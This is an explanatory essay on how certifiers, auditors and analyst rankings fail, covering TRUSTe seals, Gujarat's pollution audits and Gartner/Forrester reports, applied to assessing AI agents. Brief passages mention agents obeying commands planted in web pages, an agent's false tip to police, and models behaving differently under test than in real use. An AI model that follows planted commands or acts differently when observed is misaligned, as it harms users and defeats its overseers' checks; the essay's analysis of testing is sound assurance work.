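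The seal's scope was also narrow. In 1999, users discovered that music software from RealNetworks, a TRUSTe member, was secretly reporting their listening habits. TRUSTe declined to investigate because the software worked through the internet "but only indirectly through a Web site visit". When AOL gave members' details to telemarketers that year, TRUSTe took no action because the seal covered aol.com and not members.aol.com, where AOL sent people when they joined.

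### Edelman's test

Edelman started with a large internet provider's list of roughly half a million of the most visited sites. To assess how each site actually behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, and he disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's robots entered a new email address into each web form they found and counted the messages that came back. They also downloaded programs, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. SiteAdvisor also tested for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman then matched the results against the member lists of TRUSTe and of BBBOnline, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations that handle complaints.

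| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe-certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. About one in 264 untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with one in 591 trustworthy ones, so the seal multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45. The lax certifier's seal in the earlier invented example multiplied them by 1.6. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less.

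Edelman checked whether TRUSTe's members did worse simply because they were different kinds of sites. He controlled for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org, and the association between having a seal and being untrustworthy weakened somewhat but remained clear. Complexity is a more serious concern, because a site with sign-up forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of plain text and is also more likely to want a privacy seal. When Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did worse, but by less. A rough conversion of his estimate suggests that they were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as comparable sites, so complexity probably explains some of the original gap.

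### Why a badge can attract the wrong sellers

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which means that when a badge is easy to get, weaker sellers seek it most eagerly. Insurers face the same problem, because people who expect to make claims are keener to buy cover. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal, but an unknown site that makes its money from spam may gain a lot. Sites can measure the gain by showing the seal to a random half of their visitors and comparing sign-up rates.

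In the earlier arithmetic, the certifier examined every vendor. Real certifiers examine only those who apply, which can change the result completely. Suppose there are 97,500 good sites and 2,500 bad ones, and that 1% of the good sites and 4% of the bad ones apply for a seal. The certifier receives 975 good applicants and 100 bad ones. Suppose it does a fairly serious job, passing 92% of the good applicants and failing half of the bad ones. Then 897 good sites and 50 bad ones get the seal:

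50 / (897 + 50) = 0.053, or about 5.3%.

Among the sites without a seal, 2.5% are bad. These invented numbers come very close to Edelman's real ones, even though the certifier in the example is much better at spotting bad applicants than a coin toss between all comers would be. The factor by which its seal multiplies the odds that a site is good has two parts:

(1% / 4%) × (92% / 50%) = 0.46.

The first part describes who applies, and the second describes how well the certifier screens them. If bad sites are four times as likely to apply, the certifier has to fail more than 77% of those applicants before its seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy.

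Edelman could see which sites held a seal but not which had applied, so his data can't show whether untrustworthy sites were more eager to apply or TRUSTe's screening was lax. The result doesn't depend on competing raters inflating their ratings, since TRUSTe was the dominant seal.

Sites would stop paying for the seal if users learned to ignore it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some users learn slowly and others never learn. The first members were respectable companies that wanted to head off regulation, and their reputation made the seal worth having for less respectable ones. Old membership lists support this. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers all members, not just the popular sites.) But Edelman had to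 judge the early members by their later behaviour. Bad sites that had since closed may be missing, which would make the early members look more trustworthy than they were.

### Why BBBOnline did better

BBBOnline also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so who paid can't explain the difference between the two seals. A more plausible explanation is how applicants were checked. An applicant to BBBOnline had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. The local bureaus were also close enough to know something about the businesses they judged.

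The evidence that BBBOnline's members were better than average is thin, however. If they had been no better, there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad ones among the 287, and Edelman's estimate of BBBOnline's advantage isn't statistically significant. He writes that the advantage also holds among complex sites, but the figure in his table is negative, which may be a misprint. The safest reading is that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's problem, but it is less certain that its seal was a positive sign.

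BBBOnline's privacy seal had stricter checks than TRUSTe's but was less successful commercially. It had a backlog of applications and reported only 631 certificates in all. BBBOnline stopped taking applications in 2007 and closed the seal in July 2008, when TRUSTe had more than 2,000 members. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had some 50,000 members and checked each less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy.

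### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman first published his results in September 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog on September 25. It called its process rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor, though a useful monitoring tool, was not "an authority on privacy".

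The rejection rate is weak evidence. The certifier in the example above also rejects 12% of its applicants (128 of 1,075), yet the sites with its seal are riskier than those without it.

TRUSTe's better argument is that it required members to make changes. If every member improved as a result, members could be worse than average but still better than they would have been without TRUSTe. Edelman compared sites at one moment, so he can't rule this out. But TRUSTe didn't say how large the changes were, and rewording a privacy policy would have counted.

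TRUSTe was also right that the study measured something other than compliance with its requirements. Edelman gave an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site offering "free" gifts, and received 485 messages a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have kept every promise that TRUSTe checked. The study therefore doesn't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard, but it does show that the seal was a poor guide to spam and spyware, which Edelman thought mattered more to users than the official requirements did. TRUSTe conceded part of this when it wrote that an accreditation programme "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

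TRUSTe did badly on the four sites that Edelman had named. It said that two had left the programme, that a database error had put a third on its member list, and that the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its tracking software to a new programme. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the first two had held seals for at least 8 and 13 months and had behaved badly throughout. Some of the sites listed by mistake had stayed on the list for 17 months or more. Webhancer was still displaying its seal, though Edelman had repeatedly seen its software install itself without consent.

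### Reviews that didn't take place

Edelman, who tested websites from outside, couldn't see whether TRUSTe was doing the work it described, but the FTC could. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement of charges that TRUSTe had deceived consumers. TRUSTe's website had said that companies with its seal were recertified every year. According to the FTC, TRUSTe failed to recertify companies more than 1,000 times from 2006 until January 2013. The FTC also charged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how and when it certified sites. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in March 2015, records that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

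TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, defended the company's record in a blog post quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). He said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total and involved clients on multi-year contracts, most of whom TRUSTe reviewed every other year. That makes the lapse smaller, but visitors could not tell which sites TRUSTe had skipped. It is also unclear from the FTC's count how many of those sites would have failed a review.

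A certifier can also run checks that miss what they are meant to find. In 2017 New York's attorney general reached a $100,000 settlement with TRUSTe over its certification of children's websites. According to the announcement, reprinted in the Madison County Courier as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*, TRUSTe's electronic scans for illegal trackers often left out most or all of a customer's children's pages. When the scans did find trackers, TRUSTe accepted customers' word that they were legal.

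### From privacy to trust in general

Few people who saw a seal knew what it covered. *Do Consumers Understand What WebTrust Means?* (Portz, Strong and colleagues, 2000) found that 22% of participants thought WebTrust, a seal issued by accountants, meant that customers were "absolutely protected against fraud", and 59% thought the accountant had approved the site's business practices. In a 2003 study described by Connolly, 15% of consumers recognised a seal the researchers had made from clip art, nearly twice as many as recognised WebTrust.

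Professionals also took the seal as a sign of safety. Even in an article about the FTC's charges, the Workplace Privacy Report (2014), a law firm's blog, wrote that people recognised the TRUSTe seal as marking a safe place for an online transaction. TRUSTe's name encouraged that reading, but the company told users in its terms and conditions not to rely on its certifications.

TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells a seal to AI companies, the Responsible AI Certification, which it launched in March 2024. TrustArc (2024) described it as "focused explicitly on data protection and privacy", but the sales page for TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* lists "Safe" among the things the certification assesses. TrustArc also advises applicants on how to close the gaps it finds before it certifies them.

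In August 2025 Treasure Data, which sells customer-data software, announced that it had earned the certificate for products including a platform for building AI agents. The company said in its press release that "as AI agents grow more autonomous, trust becomes even more essential", and presented the certificate as validation that its processes followed principles such as fairness and transparency. The release did not mention any test of what the agents do. Good data handling is worth having, but it is a small part of agent safety. For example, a privacy reviewer would probably have found little wrong with the anonymous false tip to the Philadelphia police.

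## Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, changed who chose and paid the auditors of a few hundred factories. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings to see whether the reports had become more truthful. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) could therefore compare what the auditors reported with what the factories emitted. The evidence on bonds and TRUSTe was less direct, because economists had to wait for bonds to default and Edelman had to judge TRUSTe by tests of something other than what it had promised.

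### Audits that cost less than the work

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

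The court knew about the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. If a plant broke the pollution limits, the board could cut off its water and power or shut it down. These were real threats, since about one in ten plants in the study had lost a utility connection in the previous year.

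The low price of audits was a sign that the safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices many auditors can't have done all the sampling and laboratory work, so they must have invented some of the readings. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily.

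### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two audit years, the researchers put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, so plants could no longer pick their own. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, regardless of what the auditor reported. The fee was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.

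Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the colleges' visits were unannounced. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

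Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers hadn't told auditors this might happen and didn't share the results with the board.

### What the repeated readings showed

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that many auditors were skipping the measurement and writing down a safe number rather than hiding a bad reading.

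The table gives approximate figures for all the pollutants together, worked out from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the old rules passed about two thirds of the readings that were really over the limit, and auditors under the new rules passed about one in seven. If they passed every reading within the limit, an auditor's pass multiplied the odds that a reading was within the limit by about 1.5 under the old rules and 7 under the new ones. The invented lax and strict certifiers in the earlier arithmetic had factors of 1.6 and 9.5, so the gap between them was plausible.

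Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the result can't be due to more honest firms volunteering for the experiment. A buyer may therefore learn less from an assessor's name and qualifications than from who picked and paid the assessor for that job.

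About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

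However, the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. The estimated drop in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

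Around three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, under either set of rules. Some had closed or claimed exemption, while others chose to risk the penalty. Some especially dirty plants seem to have skipped their audits under the old rules, a problem that better auditors can't fix.

### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and had too few plants to test each one separately. They argue that each measure depends on the others. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. A randomly assigned auditor who earns too little to pay a laboratory will probably keep inventing numbers.

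There is some separate evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. When these payments began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at the other plants. But the timing wasn't random, and the researchers had just shown auditors their accuracy scores for the first year, which may also have contributed to the jump.

The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. After the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, the firms that audited those plants reported more accurately under the old rules, even though the plants still chose and paid them. This suggests that back-checks can help without the other reforms.

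### Car tests and factory inspections

New York State fixed the fee for car emissions tests, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but let drivers choose the tester. Most testing stations also did repairs, which were worth far more to them than the fee, so they had a reason to keep drivers happy.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each new competitor removed roughly one failure in a hundred. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, so local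 competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating.

Competition between stations does seem to cause some of the leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after a lot of driving. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks on the older cars but only one on the newer cars, which made the trick harder to use on the newer cars. A test with less room for manipulation thus removed most of the effect of competition, even though drivers still chose and paid the station.

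*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 inspections of factory working conditions in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the inspection than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before, or when the team had less experience or training.

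This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody repeated the inspections, and a supplier that pays for its own inspection may simply run a better factory. Still, the result is consistent with Gujarat's. The finding about returning inspectors is a reason to rotate even honest assessors, since people who have inspected a place before tend to look where they looked last time. Missed violations can be deadly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A respected standard for working conditions prohibited these hazards, and auditors had certified weeks earlier that the factory met it.

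### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat's board adopted much of the package for the whole state in January 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, the new scheme included random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL adds that software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can influence who audits which plant. Neither organisation lists paying auditors for accuracy among the adopted measures.

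Random assignment lasted at least five years, since Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) describes the board's plans to assign auditors randomly for 2020–21. It is less clear whether the reports stayed truthful. According to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the reports were not public and left out data on chimney emissions, "defeating the very purpose" of the scheme. This omission is serious because, in the experiment, auditors under the old rules had falsely reported nearly a third of air readings as within the limit. Duflo and colleagues had also warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. A new round of independent readings would show whether they have.

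America's Environmental Protection Agency cited the Gujarat experiment in guidance to its regulators, and in August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that assign projects to auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for letting a government official's report override the auditor's if they conflict, and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian audits will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the experiment's reforms depend on one another, random assignment without those additions may achieve much less than the experiment did.

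### What a second assessor can measure again in an agent

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two engineers can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect broadly similar readings. Because individual readings still differ, the researchers judged auditors on their average error. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so a second assessor has to compare failure rates across many sessions.

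Suppose an assessor reports that an agent obeys commands planted in web pages in 1% of test sessions, when the true rate is 5%. A back-checker runs 200 sessions and challenges the report if the agent obeys them in six or more. This would catch the false report about 94% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the back-checker would wrongly challenge the report less than 2% of the time.

The comparison is fair only if both assessors test the same agent under the same conditions. The vendor would have to keep the assessed version available, with its model, instructions and tools unchanged, and the assessors would need saved copies of the test pages because live websites change. Some properties of an agent are much easier to re-measure than others.

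| Property | Can a second assessor measure it again? |
|---|---|
| How often the agent obeys planted commands in a fixed set of tests | Yes, with enough sessions on the same version |
| Whether a guardrail holds outgoing forms until a person approves them | Yes, by trying to get forms past it |
| Which tools and records the agent can reach | Yes, by checking and trying its permissions |
| How often the agent misbehaved in a customer's real work | Partly; a second reader can grade the same logs, but nobody can rerun the work under the same conditions |
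| Whether the vendor manages risk well | Partly; documents are easy to check, but honest assessors may judge them differently |
| The chance of a one-in-100,000 disaster | Hardly ever; it would take about 300,000 realistic sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing one |
| How the agent will behave in a setting that nobody has tried | No |

Even a result that every assessor can reproduce may be misleading. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that switched on the pollution controls when it detected a test, so a second laboratory running the same test would have got the same clean result. Yet some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to AEI, an American think tank.

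An agent might behave differently in tests than in real use even if nobody planned it. Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests, so the difference doesn't necessarily make the vendor look better, but repeating the test wouldn't have revealed a difference in either direction. Gujarat's auditors had a related problem because they arranged their visits in advance, and a plant could run more cleanly for the day. The colleges visited unannounced, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is to test it through an ordinary customer account, without telling the vendor, and compare the results with a random sample of logs from real work.

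## Gartner, Forrester and other analyst rankings

Companies buying AI software often start with a ranking by Gartner or Forrester, two American research firms that compare technology vendors. Their analysts judge each vendor by its questionnaire answers, its demonstrations and its customers' opinions. Most of that judgment is opinion, so nobody can check it by repeating a measurement, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did with chimney readings. Neither firm's published method requires testing how an agent behaves.

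### How analysts make a ranking

Gartner's best-known ranking is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that places vendors in one market along two axes. "Ability to Execute" is roughly how well a vendor builds, sells and supports its product now, and "Completeness of Vision" is how well it understands where the market is going. Vendors that do well on both are Leaders. Challengers are strong mainly in execution, Visionaries mainly in vision, and Niche Players in neither, though a Niche Player may serve one industry or region very well.

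Analyst rankings leave out many vendors. According to Gartner's *FAQ*, its analysts select vendors by market presence, which typically means a minimum revenue or number of customers, as well as by product features and customer interest. Gartner measures customer interest partly by what its own clients ask about, so its analysts can easily miss a small firm whose customers don't subscribe to Gartner. Forrester similarly left OneTrust and ModelOp out of a 2025 ranking partly because they had too little "mindshare" among its enterprise clients, according to Spotlight AR's *Vendor Movements*. A vendor's absence from a ranking is therefore very weak evidence against its product.

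Forrester's ranking, the Forrester Wave, takes about 18 weeks to produce. Under Forrester's published method, vendors have about four weeks to complete a questionnaire and name some reference customers. Over the next two weeks they brief the analyst on their strategy and demonstrate the product, sometimes following scenarios that Forrester has written. The analyst interviews or surveys the reference customers, scores each vendor on each criterion, and weights the criteria by importance. Vendors then see their scores and can object.

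Vendors can dispute Forrester's facts, but not its criteria, weightings or reading of customer feedback. Gartner also lets every vendor check for factual errors, and it doesn't let vendors withdraw from a Magic Quadrant. If a vendor won't cooperate with a Wave, Forrester may score it on estimates, and the vendor loses its right to object. These rules give analyst rankings an advantage over the credit ratings of structured products, because vendors can't block the publication of placements they dislike.

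Vendors choose their own reference customers, however, and will naturally put forward satisfied ones. Forrester does forbid vendors to ask references to change their answers, and its analysts sometimes talk to other customers. But suppose an agent has caused a serious incident at 10% of the companies that use it. Three customers chosen at random would have a 73% chance of including none of them, and three chosen by the vendor would almost certainly include none. Reference calls are much better for finding out whether the software is easy to use and whether the support staff are good.

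The analyst may not see much of the product either. A Gartner head of research told The Register (2012) that product demonstrations weren't compulsory for a Magic Quadrant. Gartner may be stricter now, but it has promised vendors shorter questionnaires (Gartner, 2025), and Rockhold, in *Gartner’s Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence*, describes a "significant reduction" in the number of questions. According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, the firm also cut the time it takes to produce its recurring flagship reports by 75%. More up-to-date reports are useful in such a fast-changing market, but a shorter questionnaire leaves less room for questions about safety.

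Forrester's *We Do Diligence* reports the time spent on two Waves covering companies that run other firms' cybersecurity. Together, they took 77 hours of demonstrations, customer calls and fact-checking with vendors, and about 95 hours of scoring, review and editing. That averages about 86 hours per Wave, or roughly two working weeks for a whole market. This is a reasonable amount of time to form an opinion of a group of vendors, but far too little to test a dozen agents.

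The product may also have changed by the time a buyer reads about it. Forrester evaluates what is on sale by the questionnaire deadline, about 14 weeks before publication. If a buyer reads the report nine months after publication, the evaluation is about a year old, and the vendor may have replaced the agent's model more than once since then.

### What the criteria cover

Gartner uses 15 weighted criteria for its Magic Quadrants. The table groups them by subject and shows how many require any test of how an agent behaves.

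| Subject | Gartner's criteria | Require a test of agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Products and services; product strategy; innovation | 0 of 3 |
| Marketing and sales | Marketing execution; marketing strategy; sales execution and pricing; sales strategy | 0 of 4 |
| The company and its market | Viability; operations; market responsiveness; market understanding; business model; industry strategy; geographic strategy | 0 of 7 |
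| Customers | Customer experience | 0 of 1 |

An analyst who has seen good test results could count them under "products and services". A vendor whose agents kept causing trouble would presumably get worse customer reviews and eventually slip down the ranking. But a vendor can become a Leader without showing anyone a test result, and more of the criteria are about marketing and sales than about the product.

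Gartner publishes a companion report called Critical Capabilities, which compares products by use case and comes closer to what a buyer of agents needs. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, says it scored 3.81 out of 5 for governing AI agents in one of these reports, which put it in the top three, and 3.90 for risk and compliance, the highest among 13 vendors. A buyer can learn from these scores which products Gartner's analysts prefer, but not whether 3.81 is safe enough, because the scores don't correspond to any failure rate.

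Forrester's Wave on AI governance solutions, from the third quarter of 2025, covered 10 vendors and 19 criteria, according to Collibra, one of the ten. The criterion that sounds closest to safety testing, "AI Quality and Testing Workflows", appears to concern the tools that a product gives customers for testing their own AI systems. Credo AI got the top score on it, and *Credo AI Named a Leader in The Forrester Wave™* (Jana, 2025) counts 12 criteria on which the company scored 5 out of 5. However, a company with excellent testing tools can still deploy an agent that it has hardly tested.

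Forrester also intends its criteria to be "differentiating, rather than exhaustive". This makes sense for a comparison, because scoring a feature that every vendor has doesn't help rank them. It works less well for judging safety, because a weakness that every vendor shares doesn't affect the ranking either. If all ten products were equally bad at catching commands planted in web pages, a criterion on planted commands wouldn't change their order.

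### What analysts had covered by December 2026

The two firms had published at least five reports by then that a buyer of agents might consult.

| Report | Date | Products covered | Ranks vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester Wave: AI Governance Solutions | Q3 2025 | Software for setting AI policies, classifying risks and auditing compliance | Yes |
| Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents | February 2026 | Software that supervises agents and blocks risky actions | No |
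| Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms | June 2026 | Software for overseeing a company's AI systems | Yes |
| Forrester Wave: AI Platforms | Q3 2026 | Platforms for building and running AI applications | Yes |
| Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management Platforms | October 2026 | Software for controlling agents' security, governance and costs | Yes |

None of the five rankings compares agents by how safely they behave. Most cover software that companies buy to supervise their agents, which is useful but separate from the agents themselves. Forrester plans a Wave on the leading AI developers' platforms for the first quarter of 2027, which could assess the agents more directly.

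The guide to guardian agents is the most directly related to safety. A guardian agent is a kind of guardrail that watches other agents and steps in when one is about to do something it shouldn't. Gartner wants these products to give a company a view of its agents, check them continuously and enforce rules while they run. A guardian agent that did all this might have stopped the tip to the Philadelphia police, if somebody had told it to treat web forms as risky.

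Gartner doesn't rank vendors in a Market Guide. Daily Security Review's *Gartner Publishes Its First Market Guide for Guardian Agents* explains that a Market Guide is meant to define a new market and tell clients what to expect in the short term. Gartner names some "representative vendors" as examples, but being listed doesn't mean a product is better than its competitors.

Gartner reserves Magic Quadrants for markets that are "established, distinct and viable". AI governance only partly fit that description in June 2026. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, celebrated the first ranking of "a market category that is still taking shape". Analysts have little history to go on in a market this young, so they can't know which vendors' customers will have fewer incidents over five years.

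Gartner has a good commercial reason to move quickly, because its clients want help managing AI agents. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant*, reports Gartner's prediction that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner also found that under 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for agents. Those companies need software to track their agents, and a ranking of agent management platforms is a reasonable place to look for it.

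Microsoft and IBM both announced that they were Leaders in that ranking (Abdo and Smith, 2026, *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*; Livingston and Ashoori, 2026, *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*). Both companies also sell agents, so a buyer could easily take "Leader in AI agent management" as praise for the agents, when Gartner's analysts had judged the software that manages them.

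### From a listing to "recognition"

Gartner published its guide to guardian agents on 25 February 2026. The next day, NeuralTrust (2026) said in a press release that Gartner had "recognized" it as a representative vendor. Mogilevsky (2026) used the same word for Astrix, a security company, in *Astrix Named in the Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, and Polygraf AI used it for itself. AgilePoint put its listing under the heading "Gartner Recognition" and named Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft beneath itself.

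In June, Trustible (2026) announced in a press release headline that it was "recognized" in the Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms. It had received an honorable mention, which Gartner gives to vendors it doesn't place on the chart. Truyo, which Gartner named a Leader in the same report, also described itself as "recognized". Vendors therefore use the word whether Gartner listed them as an example, left them off the chart or placed them at the top of it. None of these announcements is false, but a buyer who sees only the headline can't tell which kind of recognition the vendor received.

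Gartner earns money from this kind of publicity. It sells vendors the right to distribute copies of its reports, called reprints, and promotes the service as a way to "produce greater marketing ROI" (return on investment). It offers reprints of Magic Quadrants and also of Market Guides, which list vendors without ranking them. In *Market Guide Reprint Tips*, Mavrakis tells vendors why a guide appeals to buyers and how to "message" it.

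Gartner requires written approval before a client uses its content in a press release. In its *Content Compliance Checklist*, it also tells vendors to make Gartner's logos at least 10% smaller than their own. But these rules still let vendors call themselves "recognized", and they protect Gartner's name more than they help buyers understand what a listing is worth.

Gartner also states that it endorses no vendor in its research and doesn't advise buyers to choose only those with the highest ratings. This disclaimer appears on pages such as Bigeye's *Gartner Market Guide for AI Guardian Agents*. Forrester has a similar one, which IBM reproduces under its announcement of a Leader placement.

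Vendors can't hide a poor placement from the analysts' subscribers, but they can choose which placements to advertise, and Gartner's plan to publish more reports of every type will give them more to choose from. Suppose five reports cover overlapping markets and a vendor has a 20% chance of being a Leader in each. If the results were independent, the vendor would have a 67% chance of being a Leader in at least one. Real results are correlated, so the true figure would be lower. A buyer can ask for the vendor's placement in all five.

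### Who pays the analysts

Gartner's revenue in 2025 was $6.5 billion. Subscriptions to its research and advice, which it calls Insights, brought in $5.07 billion, or 78%. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. Gartner doesn't report reprints as a separate segment, so it is hard to tell how much it makes from vendors' advertising.

Most of Gartner's subscription money comes from outside the technology industry. Its *2024 Annual Report* attributes "a little under one quarter" of contract value, the yearly value of its subscriptions, to technology vendors. Contract value was $5.26 billion at the end of 2024, so vendors were paying somewhat less than $1.3 billion a year and other clients about $4 billion. Vendors also pay separately for reprints and conference stands.

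This is a much healthier arrangement than in credit ratings, where most of the money comes from the companies being rated. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a vendor would spend an extra $300,000 with Gartner in return for a better placement, and that Gartner would lose 1% of its other subscriptions, or $40 million, if clients found out. Gartner would profit only if the chance of discovery were below 0.75%. Mathis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model of a rater with other income to protect.

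An overly generous placement in a Magic Quadrant could well go unnoticed, though, because it leads to nothing as visible as a default. Analysts can reasonably disagree about a vendor's vision, and a buyer who is disappointed with a Leader may blame its own staff for setting the product up badly.

Both firms have rules to keep vendors' money from influencing rankings. Gartner (2025) separates evaluative research, such as Magic Quadrants, from the advice it sells to vendors. Analysts who give that advice may not discuss research in progress or tell a vendor how to improve its position. From the start of a Forrester evaluation until publication, the analyst declines to advise any vendor in the ranking about that market. Gartner also has an ombudsman's office that takes vendors' complaints about its methods or published research. The office is part of Gartner, so it isn't an outside check like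 the one the colleges provided in Gujarat, but a vendor that believes an analyst has broken the rules has good reason to use it.

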